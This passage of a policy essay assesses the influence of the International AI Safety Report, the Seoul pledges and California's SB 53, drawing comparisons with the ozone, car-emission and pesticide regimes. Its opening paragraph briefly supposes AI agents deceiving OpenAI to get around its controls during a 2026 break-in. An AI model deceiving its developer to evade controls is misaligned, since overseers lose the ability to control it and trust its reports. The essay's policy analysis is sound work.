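Even the working group's influence is hard to isolate. The group favoured a narrow definition of an incident at first, so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones. The legislature adopted a narrow definition, but the committee explains this as a concession to the bill's opponents. Under that definition, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI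 to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 is more visibly connected to the companies' own promises. A large developer must publish a framework that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes its safeguards, much as companies had agreed to do in Seoul. METR prints passages from the law next to the companies' policies, and the two match closely. The law also requires developers to comply with what they publish. Stelling and colleagues put the fine at up to $1 million each time a company violates its framework, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

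Companies that can be fined for breaking their own promises have a reason to promise less. Zhu's data don't show this happening so far. In revisions completed before the law took effect in January 2026, 78 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72 per cent in later revisions. These figures come from only a few revisions, and companies may have started weakening their promises earlier because they expected the law.

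The evidence of influence in China is much weaker. In the discussion that Brookings summarised in the summer of 2026, participants said that the report's three classes of risk now appear in Chinese AI law. They were well informed and may be right, but so far this is only their recollection. Any committee classifying the dangers of AI might come up with misuse, malfunction and effects on society without having read the report. A convincing case would need the Chinese wording, its date, and some sign that the drafters had consulted Bengio's text. China's panel member could have brought the ideas back, but this is a guess.

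The network of government institutes that evaluate AI came more directly from something governments signed. In Seoul, leaders declared a shared ambition to link their institutes, and that November officials met in San Francisco to found the network. Its members have since run joint tests, partly to find out why different teams get different results from the same model. The scientific report had no visible part in this. The Seoul text probably made the network easier to set up, because officials then had their leaders' permission to spend time on it. But the British and American institutes already existed and might have worked together anyway.

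### What makes an assessment influential

Researchers have studied how scientific reports affect policy for longer in the environmental field. Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson edited a 2006 book that compared scientific assessments of climate change, ozone loss, acid rain and other problems. They found that most assessments had little direct effect on policy. The assessments that did have an effect were those that users considered relevant to a decision they faced, credible as science, and legitimate, meaning that the process had treated their views and interests fairly. Officials in Ottawa and Washington can therefore judge the same report differently.

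Assessments of the ozone layer are the usual example of success. In 1985 governments agreed on a convention to protect the layer, but it did not limit any chemicals. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve the use of the main ozone-destroying gases. The protocol also requires them to review their limits at least every four years, using assessments from panels of experts. Governments do not approve these assessments line by line, as they do the climate panel's summaries, but they must make a decision after receiving them. In 1990 they decided to replace the halving with a complete phase-out.

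This success depended on the industry as well as the science. A few companies made the gases, and the largest expected to sell substitutes. Frontier AI also has few producers, but no substitute for capability is available to them. Climate assessments have been at least as thorough, but governments have responded much more slowly because cutting emissions costs far more.

The International AI Safety Report is strongest on credibility. The experts behind the 2026 edition hold differing views. Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, a member of the writing group, are both known for doubting forecasts of imminent superintelligence. The US government's absence has done very little harm to that credibility, since American academics helped write the report and the largest American developers reviewed it.

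The record on relevance is mixed. The report comes out in time for summits, but no government has to decide anything when it arrives, and the New Delhi declaration did not mention it. The ozone panels never had this problem, because the protocol puts their findings on the agenda.

The Americans' absence does more harm here, because the report has lost its channel to the government with authority over most of the leading developers. The harm may be temporary, because the new Congress will have several AI bills to consider from January, and its members can read the report regardless of the White House's view of it.

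A report's legitimacy depends on who feels left out of it. Frank Biermann, a contributor to the 2006 book, found that Indian experts distrusted early global assessments in which few scientists from developing countries had taken part. The AI report avoids the worst of this problem because its panel includes members from India, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia as well as China. However, Britain drew up the first rules and still runs half of the secretariat.

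The United States is a different case because it was not shut out. It had a seat and commented on drafts of the second edition, so its departure does not make the process unfair to anyone else. But the departure does give American officials an excuse to oppose rules that other governments base on the report. Those rules will fall mainly on American companies, and the officials can say that the United States never accepted the report's account of the risks. An American name on the report would have weakened that excuse without ruling it out, as the American reservations about the climate panel's 2018 report showed.

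### Theatre or preparation

Sceptics think voluntary texts take the place of law. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the Seoul pledges the work of "self-selected participants" who can revise them unilaterally, and argues that no institution can compel a leading developer to delay or withdraw a model. Two months after the paper appeared, the US Commerce Department compelled Anthropic to do so. But it used export controls, which did not depend on any AI pledge, so the case offers little support for pledges.

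Sceptics can point to European carmakers. In 1998 the carmakers' association promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, and partly because of that promise, the European Union held off from legislating for about ten years. The 2008 average was about 154 grams. The EU then passed a law with fines and a target of 130 grams for 2015, which the industry met two years early, at least in official tests.

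The opposite view is that non-binding texts prepare governments for binding ones, by settling definitions and routines while the stakes are still low. The rules on international trade in dangerous pesticides developed this way. In 1989 two UN bodies began a voluntary procedure under which governments could refuse imports of listed chemicals, and exporting countries were expected to respect the refusal. Officials ran it for nine years, long enough to learn which chemicals to list and whom to notify. In 1998 governments turned the procedure into a treaty, the Rotterdam Convention, which came into force in 2004. The United States has signed but not ratified it.

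The carmakers' promise was also useful. It came with a system for monitoring the emissions of new cars, which the later law needed. In both cases, the useful part of the voluntary text was a routine that somebody carried out and others could observe. The frontier safety frameworks include such routines, which is probably why California lawmakers could build on them. The government institutes' joint tests are also routines of this kind, and the US-China incident channel would be one if the two governments used it for minor incidents. The Bletchley Declaration and its successors set up very little that a law could adopt.

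Sceptics have a stronger case where a government uses the prospect of an international text to justify postponing its own law. Britain is doing this now by seeking agreement through the G20 before it legislates on AI. Its position resembles the EU's bargain with the carmakers, except that the carmakers had accepted a numerical target and a deadline.
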